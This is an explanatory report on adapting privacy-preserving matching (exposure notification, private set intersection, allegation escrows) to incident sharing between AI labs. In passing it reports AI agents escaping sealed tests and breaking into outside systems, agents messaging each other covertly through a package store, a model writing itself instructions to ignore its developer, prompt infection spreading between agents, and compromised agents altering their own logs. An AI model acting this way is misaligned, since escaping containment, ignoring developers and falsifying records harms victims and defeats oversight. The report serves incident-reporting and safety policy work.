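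GovAI and the Forum agree that companies need some protection to speak candidly, but neither proposes hiding the reporter's name from the recipient. One of GovAI's recommendations would make anonymity harder, because it calls for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. If a hacked company could always tell which lab's agent had broken in, it could name that lab even if the lab's own report did not.

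## Which parts of exposure notification fit incidents at AI labs?

No published proposal appears to apply exposure notification to AI incidents. The closest ones also aim to let organisations share incidents privately, but by other means. Gekker and colleagues name anonymisation, aggregation and access control as possible methods, and leave the details to future projects. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a reporting hub whose contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, which would make their reports confidential rather than anonymous. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests removing developers' names from information that could damage their reputations. It adds that anonymity probably suits reports to other developers and outside experts better than reports to government.

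None of these proposals involves matching, so the comparison has to start from the features of the phone system.

| Feature | Phones | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Contact beforehand | Nearby phones pick up each other's random numbers | No exchange, though some incidents leave a trace at two companies |
| Items to match | 128-bit random numbers that nobody can guess | Mostly facts that a rival could guess and test |
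| What the recipient needs to know | That an exposure happened, and on which day | Usually the cause, and often the logs |
| Possible senders | Thousands of patients a day, but only Bob's own contacts for any one alert | Five other companies in the Frontier Model Forum's pilot |
| Checking in private | Each phone searches its own memory | Each lab can search its own logs |

Labs could copy the private check almost unchanged. A lab that hears of a problem elsewhere can search its own records and tell nobody what it found, just as Bob's phone does. If the lab had to announce every match, it would be admitting to an incident of its own each time.

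### The missing encounter

AI labs have no equivalent of Bob's phone picking up Alice's identifier, and it is unclear what event could serve as one. Phones record who was nearby because the virus spreads between people who are close together, but faults don't usually spread from one lab's model to a rival's. If both models fail in the same way, it is more likely because the labs trained them similarly or rely on the same software.

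Agents that exchange messages are an exception. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "prompt infection", in which malicious instructions make each agent that reads them pass them on to the next. One company's agent could infect another's much as one person infects another. But the second company can't see the route the instructions took through systems it doesn't control. A compromised agent may also reword the instructions, so a search for an exact copy would miss them.

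Better logs would help, and Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, recommend recording every message between agents. This would give companies a record similar to a phone's log of encounters, but it is unclear how long they would have to keep it. A phone can delete its records after about two weeks because older contacts no longer matter. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attack planted bit by bit could go unnoticed for longer. The Act also doesn't specify which tool calls or messages the logs must include, and the EU has postponed its high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest.

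Some incidents leave a trace at two companies. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. It didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the meantime, Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in and OpenAI presumably had records of its agents carrying it out, which is fairly close to two phones storing the same number.

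That trace connected a lab to its victim, though, rather than to a competitor. The victim, Hugging Face, also wanted to know who was responsible, which exposure notification is designed to hide. It had already reported the intrusion to the police, so an alert with only the news that it had been "exposed" would have added nothing.

Two labs might share a trace if the same attacker sent both the same prompt or attacked both from the same internet address. They might also share a tester. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testers announced on 4 August more cases of the two companies' models trying to break into outside systems. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute could see that both labs had a similar problem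 because it had tested both models. It needed no cryptography to make the connection, but it had both labs' names, as the server has users' identities in a centralised contact tracing system.

### Facts that a rival could guess

Suppose that each lab published hashes of its incidents so that others could look for matches without reading the descriptions. Each description gives the model version, the type of failure, the date and the software involved. If there are 50 possible versions, 300 types of failure, 365 dates and 1,000 pieces of software, the number of possible descriptions is

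```
50 × 300 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 5.5 billion
```

A rival could try them all in about 15 seconds at the iPhone speed used earlier for phone numbers. It would probably need only a few guesses, because it could start with the incidents it already suspected.

Some traces of an attack are easier to guess than others. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 internet addresses, so someone could recover one from its hash in about 11 seconds by trying them all. An attack prompt several paragraphs long is practically impossible to guess from scratch. But attackers share prompts, and anyone with a copy could hash it and find out which labs had encountered it. Changing a single comma would also produce a completely different hash, so two labs hit by nearly the same prompt would find no match.

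A stolen access token is the closest equivalent to an ephemeral identifier, since it is typically a long random string that both the thief and the owner have. Pustozerova and colleagues include such tokens among the things to record after an incident. But a token would again connect a lab to its victim, and it could connect two labs only if agents from both had used it.

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets parties learn which items their lists share and nothing else about the lists. It would stop outsiders from testing guesses, but a participant could still test guesses by adding them to its own list.

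Ordinary facts work well for matching reports if the recipient is allowed to read them. Wei and Heim cite a study of the US aviation regulator's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had also reported. The date, place and flight are presumably enough to show that two reports describe the same bird strike. Guessing is a problem only if labs want to hide these facts from whoever matches the reports.

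### What another lab would need to know

Bob learns from an alert that he was near an infected person on a certain day. He can act on this because doctors already know the disease and the health authority has told people what to do. The law professors Bambauer and Ray complained that this "privacy-above-all design" rarely gave users any information, because patients had to have the app, get a clinical diagnosis and then choose to report it. But users who did receive an alert knew what it was about.

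An AI lab told only that a competitor had an incident would not know where to look. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts from universities and industry about what a report on a compromised agent should cover, and arrived at 17 items in three groups.

| Part of the report | What it should record |
|---|---|
| The agent and what it did | Messages with the user; reasoning; where its data came from; everything it read or changed; how much autonomy it was allowed, and how much it had in practice |
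| What the agent could do | Limits of trust; available tools and their versions; each tool call, with its inputs and results; actions on the operating system; the agent's identity; who delegated the task; access tokens |
| Other agents and components | The planned arrangement of agents; the agents that actually took part; the rules by which they coordinated; all messages between them |

Several items come in pairs because how a system was set up can differ from what it did. An agent may have had access to ten tools and used only one. If it wrote code that exposed private data, another lab would want to know whether a person approved the code's release or the agent published it by itself, since the remedy would differ.

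The list is expert opinion, and nobody seems to have tested whether a lab that received all 17 items could prevent a similar incident. Pustozerova and colleagues wrote it for attacks on agents, but suggest that their description of the agent could also be used for incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the agent did the attacking. They leave open which items should be compulsory and how to tell whether an incident could happen elsewhere, which may be the most important question for a competitor. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends stating how often harmful outputs appear in response to relevant prompts, partly to help identify flaws that other systems share.

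This summer's investigations show how much work it takes to find a cause. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes what the agents did for about eight pages before it covers the company's initial response. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can talk to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic seems unlikely to give a competitor that kind of access.

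Most of this material would never leave the lab. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company should log from the part it should disclose, partly because somebody could attack a system subject to mandatory reporting just to force its owner to reveal trade secrets. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes one such division, in which an incident report would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. That might be enough for a jailbreak, but it would be much less useful for OpenAI's unreleased model that wrote itself instructions to ignore the developer, because the way OpenAI trained it may well have caused that behaviour.

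### Detail against anonymity

A detailed report is easier to learn from but easier to trace to its sender. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standard reports avoid free text and use broad categories, so that each contains enough reports. If the categories are too narrow, a rare combination of answers can identify the company.

Imagine a form with five questions, each with four possible answers. That gives

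```
4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations
```

If labs filed 50 reports in a year, spread evenly over the combinations, about 48 of the reports would share their combination with no other report. Real incidents would cluster more, which would protect the common types but leave the unusual ones exposed. With only two questions, there would be 16 combinations and about three reports for each, but readers might learn little more than that an agent had misbehaved during a test. Even three reports in one category would give little protection if the same lab sent all of them.

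A publisher could hide the rare combinations by adding random noise to the totals or leaving out small numbers. The usual framework for this is *differential privacy*, which limits how much a published result can depend on any one report. But Pustozerova and colleagues note that rare combinations may then disappear altogether. A new type of failure is rare when it first occurs, which is when a warning would be most useful to other labs.

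Hashing hides a report's contents only if there are too many possible combinations to try them all. A phone could hash all 1,024 in about three millionths of a second, yet 1,024 is already too many to hide a sender among 50 reports. Coarser categories would make the sender harder to identify but the contents even easier to guess.

### Five candidates

If a company sends an unsigned report to the other five in the Frontier Model Forum's six-company pilot, each recipient has five possible senders to consider. If all five are equally likely, a guess has a one in five chance of being right. Two recipients who compare notes can rule out their own companies, leaving four. If all five recipients truthfully deny sending the report, the remaining company must be the sender.

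The labs that might have sent a report are rarely equally likely, because the public knows a fair amount about these companies. Suppose that on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI had sent the other five labs an unsigned warning that an agent had escaped from a test and broken into another company. The recipients would surely have connected the warning to the announcement and asked which of their competitors was likely to be testing its models' hacking abilities that week. When OpenAI identified itself on 21 July, they would have known who sent the warning. An unsigned report stops being anonymous once the lab, the victim or a regulator publishes the same facts.

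A larger group can offer more protection, but the alliance behind SAFE would hide a bank much better than it would hide a leading lab. The alliance had more than 120 members in August, so a recipient with no other information would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the sender. SiliconANGLE lists BlackRock, Capital One and Visa among the members, and Axios adds that the SAFE draft also calls for cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Any of these might report trouble with an agent it had bought, but only a few could report that a frontier model had misbehaved during training, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined.

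Exposure notification apps had millions of users. On a day when 10,000 people reported, a stranger trying to identify the person behind a published key would have had 10,000 candidates. Bob had far fewer because he knew whom he had met. Random identifiers did not protect Alice the piano teacher, and they would not protect a lab either, because its competitors could list every possible sender.

### A bare warning

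Exposure notification looks more promising as a model if the warnings can be very short. A lab might tell the others only that someone has exploited a weakness they probably share. This leaves out most of the details that could identify the sender, and the recipients can look for the weakness in their own systems.

AI systems may share many weaknesses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* says that an attack on one system will often work on another, so a researcher might ideally report a flaw to a dozen or more organisations. Filling out all the forms could take a day or longer. A patient's phone, by contrast, uploads its keys once, and every other phone can download them.

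The events of July are the best evidence that a short warning can work. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for signs that Claude had also reached the internet. It found three incidents that neither Anthropic nor the three affected organisations had noticed at the time, according to Government Technology's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*.

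The two companies' incidents had different causes. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that ran the tests with it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A system that compared hidden descriptions of the causes would have found no match. The general news that a supposedly sealed test had not been sealed helped Anthropic, and one sentence could have conveyed it. That news reached Anthropic without any matching because OpenAI told everyone, so this is evidence for broadcasting warnings and not for the part of exposure notification that decides whom to warn.

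OpenAI might have been able to warn other labs earlier. Its technical report describes how its agents used Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, to communicate with each other in May. They compromised it in early July, causing an outage, and then used another unknown flaw in it to escape. If OpenAI had noticed the messages in May and warned its competitors, they could have had about two months to check their own package stores. Many companies use Artifactory, so naming it would probably have revealed little about the sender. But once the agents had found an unfixed flaw, a warning that named the program could also have helped attackers.

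Under the SAFE draft, the exchange could also publish detection rules, according to the Linux Foundation. Each company could run these rules privately over its own logs, much as a phone checks diagnosis keys against its stored records. The companies wouldn't need any earlier contact with each other. But someone has to understand an incident fairly well before writing a rule for it, and under SAFE, the people analysing the incident would know which company had reported it.

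OpenAI's July announcement was also public and signed, and Hugging Face had already confirmed the attack. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have searched 141,006 test runs in response to one unsigned sentence.

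## How have other organisations matched sensitive records without revealing them?

Exposure notification matches random numbers that one phone has already sent to another. Researchers have also built systems that match ordinary facts, such as the internet address of an attacker or the phone number of someone accused of sexual assault. These systems work without earlier contact between the people who hold the facts, which matters because AI labs have no equivalent of the contact between phones. But internet addresses and phone numbers are easy to guess, so plain hashes would not hide them. A secret key or a trusted party has to stop outsiders from testing guesses.

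### Comparing two lists

The basic tool is private set intersection, which reveals only the items the parties' lists have in common. Suppose one company lists 100 suspicious internet addresses, another lists 80, and 30 addresses are on both lists. In a common two-party version, the first company learns the 30 shared addresses but nothing about the other 50 on its partner's list. The second learns only the length of the first company's list. A stricter version reveals to the first company only the number of shared addresses.

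Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito (2014), in *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation*, combined the two versions so that companies could find out whether sharing was worthwhile before they shared anything. The companies first measure their overlap, for example as a fraction of all the addresses that either of them holds:

```
30 ÷ (100 + 80 − 30) = 0.2
```

If the overlap is large enough, the organisations work out which addresses they have in common and exchange what each knows about those attackers, such as when the attacks happened.

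Freudiger and his co-authors tried this on 2 billion suspicious addresses that the website DShield.org had collected over two months. Sharing improved the prediction of future attackers by up to 105%, although some ways of choosing partners hardly helped. Sharing data only about attackers that both partners had seen was almost as useful as sharing everything. The researchers counted correct predictions but not false alarms, so the result doesn't show how many harmless addresses a company might have blocked.

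They also assumed that companies would enter real data, arguing that long-term partners would eventually catch a company that lied. The work was an experiment on existing logs, not a working service. Later researchers extended the idea from pairs of companies to larger groups.

### Five universities and a threshold of three

Five universities could use the threshold form of private set intersection to find any outside address that connected to at least three of them in the past hour. None would have to reveal its other visitors.

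Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, solve it with *secret sharing*, a way of splitting information into pieces that are useful only when enough of them come together. In the simpler of their two set-ups, the universities agree on a secret key. Each university uses the key to turn an address into two numbers, c₁ and c₂, and then computes its own piece, or share:

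```
share of university i = c₁ × i + c₂ × i²
```

Suppose that one address gives c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 2, and that universities 1, 3 and 4 have recorded it. Their shares are

```
University 1:   4 × 1 + 2 × 1² =  6
University 3:   4 × 3 + 2 × 3² = 30
University 4:   4 × 4 + 2 × 4² = 48
```

They send these to an *aggregator*, a computer that has neither the key nor the addresses. The three shares are points on a curve that passes through zero, and the aggregator can check this with a fixed formula for universities 1, 3 and 4:

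```
2 × 6 − 2 × 30 + 1 × 48 = 0
```

If university 4 had sent 51, its share for a different address, the answer would have been 3 and the aggregator would have found no match. The real system does this arithmetic with numbers of up to 61 bits, so unrelated shares give zero only about once in 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tries. Two shares cannot show a match, because some suitable curve always passes through zero and any two points.

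The aggregator then tells universities 1, 3 and 4 which of their shares matched, and each looks up the corresponding address. Each of them learns that at least two others have it, but not which ones. Universities 2 and 5 learn nothing. The aggregator learns which three universities have something in common, but not what it is.

The aggregator doesn't know in advance which shares to compare. If each university has 1,000 addresses, there are ten possible groups of three universities, and trying every combination of shares would take ten billion checks. Arpaci and his co-authors reduced this by using the key to decide where each share goes in a table, so that shares of the same address land in the same place. The aggregator compares only shares in matching places:

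```
10 groups × 20 tables × 3,000 places = 600,000 checks
```

Each university needs 20 tables because two of its addresses are sometimes assigned to the same place in a table, which can hold only one. With 20 tables, the chance of missing a given match is less than one in a trillion. The universities fill the empty places with random numbers so that the aggregator can't tell which places hold real shares.

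Earlier methods were much slower. Arpaci and colleagues trace work on the problem to Kissner and Song, whose 2004 solution made the participants take turns working on encrypted data. A 2020 method by Mahdavi and colleagues needed fewer exchanges of messages, but it would have taken days to process one hour of real university logs.

### Attacks on Canadian universities

The logs came from CANARIE, which runs a network for more than 700 Canadian research and education institutions. Its intrusion detection programme has 106 participants and treats an outside address as a probable attacker if it contacts at least three institutions within a set time.

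The rule comes from *An Approach for Detecting Multi-Institution Attacks*, by Zabarah, Naman and colleagues. They studied six days of connections to 52 institutions in January 2022 and manually inspected a random sample of 387 addresses that had contacted three or more institutions. They judged 369 of these (95%) to be attackers and the other 18 harmless.

Arpaci and colleagues say the rule has a 95% *recall* rate, which would mean that it catches 95% of attackers. This seems to be a mistake, because the hand inspection shows only how many of the flagged addresses were attackers. It can't show how many attackers the rule missed, since nobody checked the addresses that had contacted only one or two institutions.

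Zabarah and colleagues report 95% recall, with a false alarm rate below 15%, for a program that predicts which addresses will become attackers in the next 24 hours. They counted an address as an attacker if it contacted enough institutions, so the recall figure doesn't show how many real attacks that rule misses.

The privacy of the matching protocol depends on every participant being *semi-honest*, meaning that they follow its steps but may study the messages they receive for extra information. In the shared-key set-up, the aggregator must also not collude with any university. If one university leaked the key, the aggregator could test every IPv4 address against everyone's shares.

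The other set-up is for groups that have no neutral party to act as aggregator. No university has the whole key. One or more *key holders* help each university compute its shares without seeing the addresses. With one key holder, the exchange works like this:

```
university sends       a = H(x)ʳ
key holder returns     b = aᴷ
university computes    b^(1/r) = H(x)ᴷ
```

Here x is the address, H is a hash function, K is the key and r is a random number that only the university knows. Raising H(x) to the power r disguises it, and the university removes the disguise at the end. This exchange is called an *oblivious pseudorandom function*. An address is still as easy to guess, but anyone testing a guess has to ask the key holder, who could notice an unusual number of requests. One of the universities can then act as aggregator, as long as at least one key holder doesn't collude with it. Preparing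 the shares takes about ten times as long.

Neither set-up checks that a university recorded the addresses it enters. Two universities could both enter the same address out of curiosity, and a match would tell them that at least one other university had seen it. Arpaci and colleagues acknowledge that private set intersection remains vulnerable to this kind of attack even when the cryptography forces participants to follow every step.

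They tested the protocol on logs that 54 institutions produced in the first week of November 2023, running it once for each hour. On average, 33 institutions had relevant connections and the longest list held about 144,000 addresses. The aggregator took 170 seconds on average and 438 seconds at most, on a server with 80 processor cores. These times are short enough for an hourly check, but they exclude the time each institution needs to prepare its shares, which was the slower step in another of their tests.

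Six AI labs would form only 20 possible groups of three, compared with 5,456 for 33 institutions, so computing time would not be the obstacle for labs. A bigger problem is that nobody is warned until the third victim has been hit. In a network of 54 institutions, a warning at that point could still protect the other 51, but among six labs, half would already have had the incident.

CANARIE uses the detection rule every day, but institutions send it their logs in readable form. Arpaci and colleagues tested the private version of the rule but do not report that CANARIE has adopted it. They write that institutions hesitate to share complete logs, although many have trusted CANARIE with theirs.

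### Adding up encrypted records

Sometimes an organisation only wants to know how common a problem is. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built for this around MISP, a platform that organisations use to record and exchange information about cyberattacks. Members of a MISP community normally upload their data to a shared database. In the new system, each organisation keeps its own records and contributes only encrypted results.

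The system relies on *homomorphic encryption*, which lets computers calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The organisations jointly create an encryption key, and none of them can decrypt the data alone. They can count their combined infections of each type, or train a model to recognise attacks. Only the person who asked the question can decrypt the answer.

The encryption protects an organisation's records even if all the others collude, but the result can still reveal information about them. For example, if three organisations learn that they had 12 infections of one type between them, and two of them had five and four, those two can share their counts and work out that the third had three. The system can also use differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results, but this is least useful when the numbers are small.

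Trocoso-Pastoriza and her or his co-authors assume that the organisations supply honest data.

Even honest participants can submit faulty data. Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues describe an earlier system, SCRAM, in which one firm's wrongly formatted data affected the results. Encryption makes such mistakes harder to spot because nobody else can see the entries.

They tested the counting on made-up data and the prediction on public data. On about a million entries from a public MISP database, their model predicted an event's threat level with 96% accuracy, with or without encryption. But the model relied heavily on details of the database entry, such as whether an analyst had finished examining the event, and they warn against treating its output as an assessment of the incident itself. The test is good evidence that encryption need not make such a model less accurate, but because it used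 no confidential records, it is weaker evidence that organisations would learn much from one another's.

MISP has a smaller role in the 2026 Canadian design. Universities that find a match would use it to send the address to the other universities in readable form.

Another approach hides the sender but leaves the report readable. Allouche, Longo and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Anonymous Data Exchange*, proposed a network in which organisations share threat information under pseudonyms. Trusted registrars, such as a national cyber-emergency team, would keep the real names to hold members to account. Because the registrars could identify senders, the reports would be confidential rather than anonymous, despite the paper's title.

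### Sealed accusations

An *allegation escrow* is meant for people who are afraid to be the first to accuse someone. It keeps an accusation sealed until others accuse the same person. Callisto, an American non-profit, surveyed more than 200 survivors of sexual assault at college and found that most thought reporting was worthwhile only if they knew they were not the only victim. A lab may be similarly reluctant to be the only one to admit a failure.

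In Callisto's first system, a single trusted party held the accusations. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) reports that 13 universities with more than 100,000 students used it. Survivors who visited their university's Callisto website were five times as likely to report as those who didn't, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to four. Visitors may already have been more inclined to report, so these figures don't show how much of the difference the escrow caused.

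*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a redesign that requires less trust. A survivor identifies the perpetrator by a phone number, an email address or a social media page. These work better than names, which people may spell differently, because the system finds only exact matches. The survivor's browser and a key server use an oblivious pseudorandom function, like the one in the Canadian design, to convert the identifier into a random-looking value. A separate server stores the encrypted accusation and looks for other accusations with the same value.

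The decryption key depends on secret sharing with a threshold of two. Each accusation supplies one point on a straight line, and the key is where the line crosses the vertical axis. It takes two points to determine the line, so the key can be recovered only after a second accusation against the same person.

After a match, a Callisto lawyer sees only the type of misconduct, the perpetrator's industry and the state where each survivor lives. That lawyer assigns each survivor an outside lawyer, who can read the full accusation, discuss the options and put the survivors in touch with each other if appropriate. Callisto's staff never have the key to the identifying details, so a court can't make them hand those details over. Attorney-client privilege is meant to protect what the outside lawyers learn. Encryption would not give AI labs' confidential reports the same protection from a court order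 if the recipient could decrypt them.

Arun and colleagues found two weaknesses in the redesign. The key server can identify who is making an accusation, though not who is being accused. If a perpetrator broke into it and saw that someone had used it soon after an assault, he could probably guess who had been accused. An attacker could also use the key server to convert a particular person's identifier, then break into the database and count the accusations that matched it.

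Their own design splits the work among several organisations, preferably in different countries and sectors, and keeps accusations secret as long as fewer than half of the organisations are compromised. Users first prove their identity, for example to a university or employer, and receive one-time credentials. They can later file an accusation without any minority of the organisations learning who they are. Once there are enough matches, a majority of the organisations can recover the accusers' names and pass them to a chosen authority.

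Each accuser also sets a threshold, the minimum number of accusations, including their own, that must open together. Someone accusing an employer or a government might want to wait for 50 others. Suppose three people accuse the same manager, with thresholds of two, three and five. All three accusations stay sealed. If a fourth person joins with a threshold of three, the accusations with thresholds of two, three and three open together, and the one with a threshold of five stays sealed.

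A guilty person could file a fake accusation against himself to find out whether anyone else had accused him. In this design, a fake accusation can detect only accusations that are waiting for the same number of further matches. If the real accusations are opened, the fake one is opened too and reveals who filed it, but that risk deters only people who are afraid of being caught. The organisations also file decoy accusations at random times to hide when real ones arrive, much as phones sent dummy uploads in exposure notification.

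According to *Cryptography for #MeToo*, a related protocol called WhoToo protects the identities of both the accuser and the accused and makes false accusations traceable. Arun and colleagues object that WhoToo gives everyone the same threshold and slows down as accusations accumulate.

None of these escrows checks whether an accusation is true. Exposure notification could rely on a laboratory test, but an escrow has only the accusers' word. Several matching accusations are more convincing than one if the accusers acted independently, but the cryptography can't establish that they did. In Callisto's design, the lawyers can ask questions only after a match.

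| System | Who could break its privacy | Use in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing attackers in pairs (2014) | A partner that enters false data | Experiment on existing logs |
| Canadian threshold matching (2026) | The aggregator with one university, or with every key holder | Tested on real logs; the live service uses readable logs |
| Encrypted MISP statistics (2022) | Participants that break the protocol's rules | Tested on made-up and public data |
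| Callisto's redesign (2018) | Someone who compromises both servers, at least in part | Built for Callisto's users |
| Escrow split among several organisations (2018) | Half or more of the organisations | Prototype |

The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Callisto Vault*, last updated in March 2026, lists Callisto's matching system as active. It is unclear how closely the current version follows the 2018 design.

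An escrow would not work well for a lab's report about its own failure. Reports from two labs would have to name something the labs have in common, such as a supplier or a software package, the way two survivors can name the same perpetrator. The first lab's warning would also stay sealed until a second lab had the same problem, too late to help the second lab. An escrow might be more useful for complaints about a shared supplier, when each lab wants to know whether others have had trouble before it speaks up.

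### What the AI security agenda leaves open

*AI Security Priorities* proposes privacy-preserving incident sharing in a single sentence and does not choose between these approaches. The sentence appears in the section on information sharing, which the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness. The methods it names include anonymisation, which removes identifying details, aggregation, which combines reports into totals, and access control, which limits who can read them. None of these would let two labs find out that they had the same problem.

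The proposal also doesn't specify whether recipients would know which lab had sent a report, who would run the system, who would hold any keys or how anyone would check that a report was true.

Gekker and colleagues favour a dedicated organisation modelled on the information sharing and analysis centres that serve finance, energy and healthcare. They warn that its systems would be a valuable target for attackers. That is a reason to divide the information among several organisations, as Arun and colleagues do, but the agenda doesn't discuss this.

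The agenda also prioritises confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected part of a computer's hardware. Gekker and colleagues recommend it for protecting AI models and the data they process, but it could also match incident reports. Arun and colleagues mention an allegation escrow that Harnik and others built using confidential computing on Intel hardware. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues decided against such hardware for their system, partly because researchers keep finding new weaknesses in it.

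Gekker and colleagues also call for a standard taxonomy of AI security incidents, which they consider a prerequisite for nearly all the other work on sharing. Matching would need one too, because two labs could describe the same failure in different words and never find a match, whereas an internet address is the same in every university's log. Standard categories would produce more matches, but categories from a short list would also be easy to guess.

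## Can an anonymous report be trusted when the sender may be a rival?

Most systems for matching sensitive records assume that participants enter true data. Universities that compare lists of attackers have little reason to lie to each other, but AI labs compete for the same customers, and a lab could gain from a false report in several ways.

### What a dishonest lab could gain

A false report could waste a competitor's time. Anthropic searched its test runs in July after a true announcement, and an invented one could prompt an equally large search if the recipients believed it. The sender would only have to write a few sentences. After a few false alarms, labs might also start to ignore real reports.

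A lab could also damage a rival's reputation by sending a false confession that appears to come from that rival. In a six-company scheme, an unsigned confession that mentions a type of product only one member sells would point to that member. The company could deny sending it, but a company that had sent it would also deny it, and nobody could confirm the denial in a truly anonymous scheme.

A third aim might be to learn a rival's secrets. An exchange could try to protect its members by publishing only totals, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone who knows the publication rules could craft reports that, combined with the totals, expose a competitor's incident. They class this as a Sybil attack. Suppose an exchange publishes the number of reports in a category only once there are at least five. A lab that suspects a rival of reporting an escaped agent files four false reports in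 that category. If a total of five then appears, the lab knows somebody else has filed one.

An attacker might provoke an incident at a rival lab so that a mandatory report reveals the rival's secrets. The attacker would gain less under a purely voluntary scheme, because the victim could stay silent. Members of SAFE would be more exposed to this attack because they would have agreed to report.

The report itself could also be a means of attack. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that if a company uses AI agents to write or analyse reports, an attacker could exploit weaknesses in those agents to make them disclose information. They present all of these as possible threats and give no example of anyone carrying one out against an AI reporting scheme.

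A lab might also want to hide its own failure. In a voluntary scheme it can say nothing, but companies have also kept quiet when the law required them to report. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers denied defects and sent misleading answers to the American road safety regulator. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified. Some US states used to exempt encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies there did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

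A lab may also send a false report in good faith. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, a compromised agent may alter its own logs, and an attacker who knows what the reports cover may design an attack that won't show up in them.

Even a true warning can look like a competitive move. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Anthropic had put its name to the warning and was helping others fix the flaws. An anonymous warning would presumably meet with more suspicion.

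### There is no swab for an AI incident

No test can confirm an AI incident the way a laboratory test confirmed Alice's infection. The events are already over, and the main record of them is usually on the reporting lab's own computers.

Running the agent again may not show whether the report is true. Pustozerova and colleagues note that agents can behave differently from one run to the next, and that an incident may arise from a combination of tools and data that never occurred in testing. The input that misled the agent may also have existed only briefly. Someone therefore has to examine evidence from the time of the incident.

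Some warnings are much easier to check than others. If a lab sends its rivals a jailbreak, they don't need to trust the sender because they can try it on their own models, though it may take many attempts since jailbreaks don't work every time. The same is true of a flaw in a program they all use. A report that a model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer is harder to check. Other labs can look for similar behaviour in their own models, but the results won't tell them whether the report was true.

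*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only three allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's, the AI Incident Database's, and one run by CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities. The ability to test a report doesn't fully explain which systems allow anonymity, since Google and OpenAI, like Anthropic, receive reports about their own products but don't allow it. These systems largely serve outside researchers and users, so they are an imperfect guide to what labs would accept from one another.

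Developers told Longpre and colleagues that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. An outsider who reports a flaw in Claude reveals little about their identity by naming the model, but a lab that reports its own incident identifies itself by doing so.

Much of the other evidence on Pustozerova and colleagues' list, such as access tokens and the agent's identity, is almost as revealing. A lab could redact these items, but each redaction leaves the recipient with less to check and makes the report easier to fake.

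### Questions for an unknown sender

Wei and Heim warn that anonymous reports may be less reliable and difficult or impossible to follow up, a point they take from a 2000 article by Barach and Small on what medicine could learn from near-miss reporting in other fields. Wei and Heim give no figure for how many anonymous reports turn out to be false. Follow-up is a problem regardless of how many are false, because an investigator who doesn't know the sender can't ask for the missing half of a log.

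An anonymous mailbox would let recipients ask the sender questions. But every answer adds detail, and among six companies a few answers could identify the sender.

Anonymity doesn't always remove the fear of exposure. Wei and Heim cite research which found that individual reporters still worried about being identified even when systems didn't collect their names. They suggest that, for companies that fear legal or competitive consequences, a scheme meant for learning could be confidential or even open, as long as it offered extra protection. One such protection would be to remove identifying details before sharing a report.

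### A recipient who keeps the name

A trusted recipient, like NASA for pilots, can check a report and ask questions without passing on the sender's name. It can also notice when one lab files four similar reports in a week, which would defeat the attack on published totals.

Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's rules on aviation incidents, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, require identifying details to be removed, and protect reporters from punishment. They take the rules as evidence that people can be required to report incidents and still be treated fairly. The rules are a useful precedent for confidentiality, though an airline's incident is probably easier to disguise among many flights than a frontier lab's is among a handful of models.

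The dedicated AI body that Gekker and colleagues favour would still need rules on who could join, how much each member could see and who would pay. The Linux Foundation says the SAFE draft calls for independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings. Axios reports that the draft would also invite government agencies as "non-controlling observers". A lab worried about regulators would want to know whether those observers could see its name.

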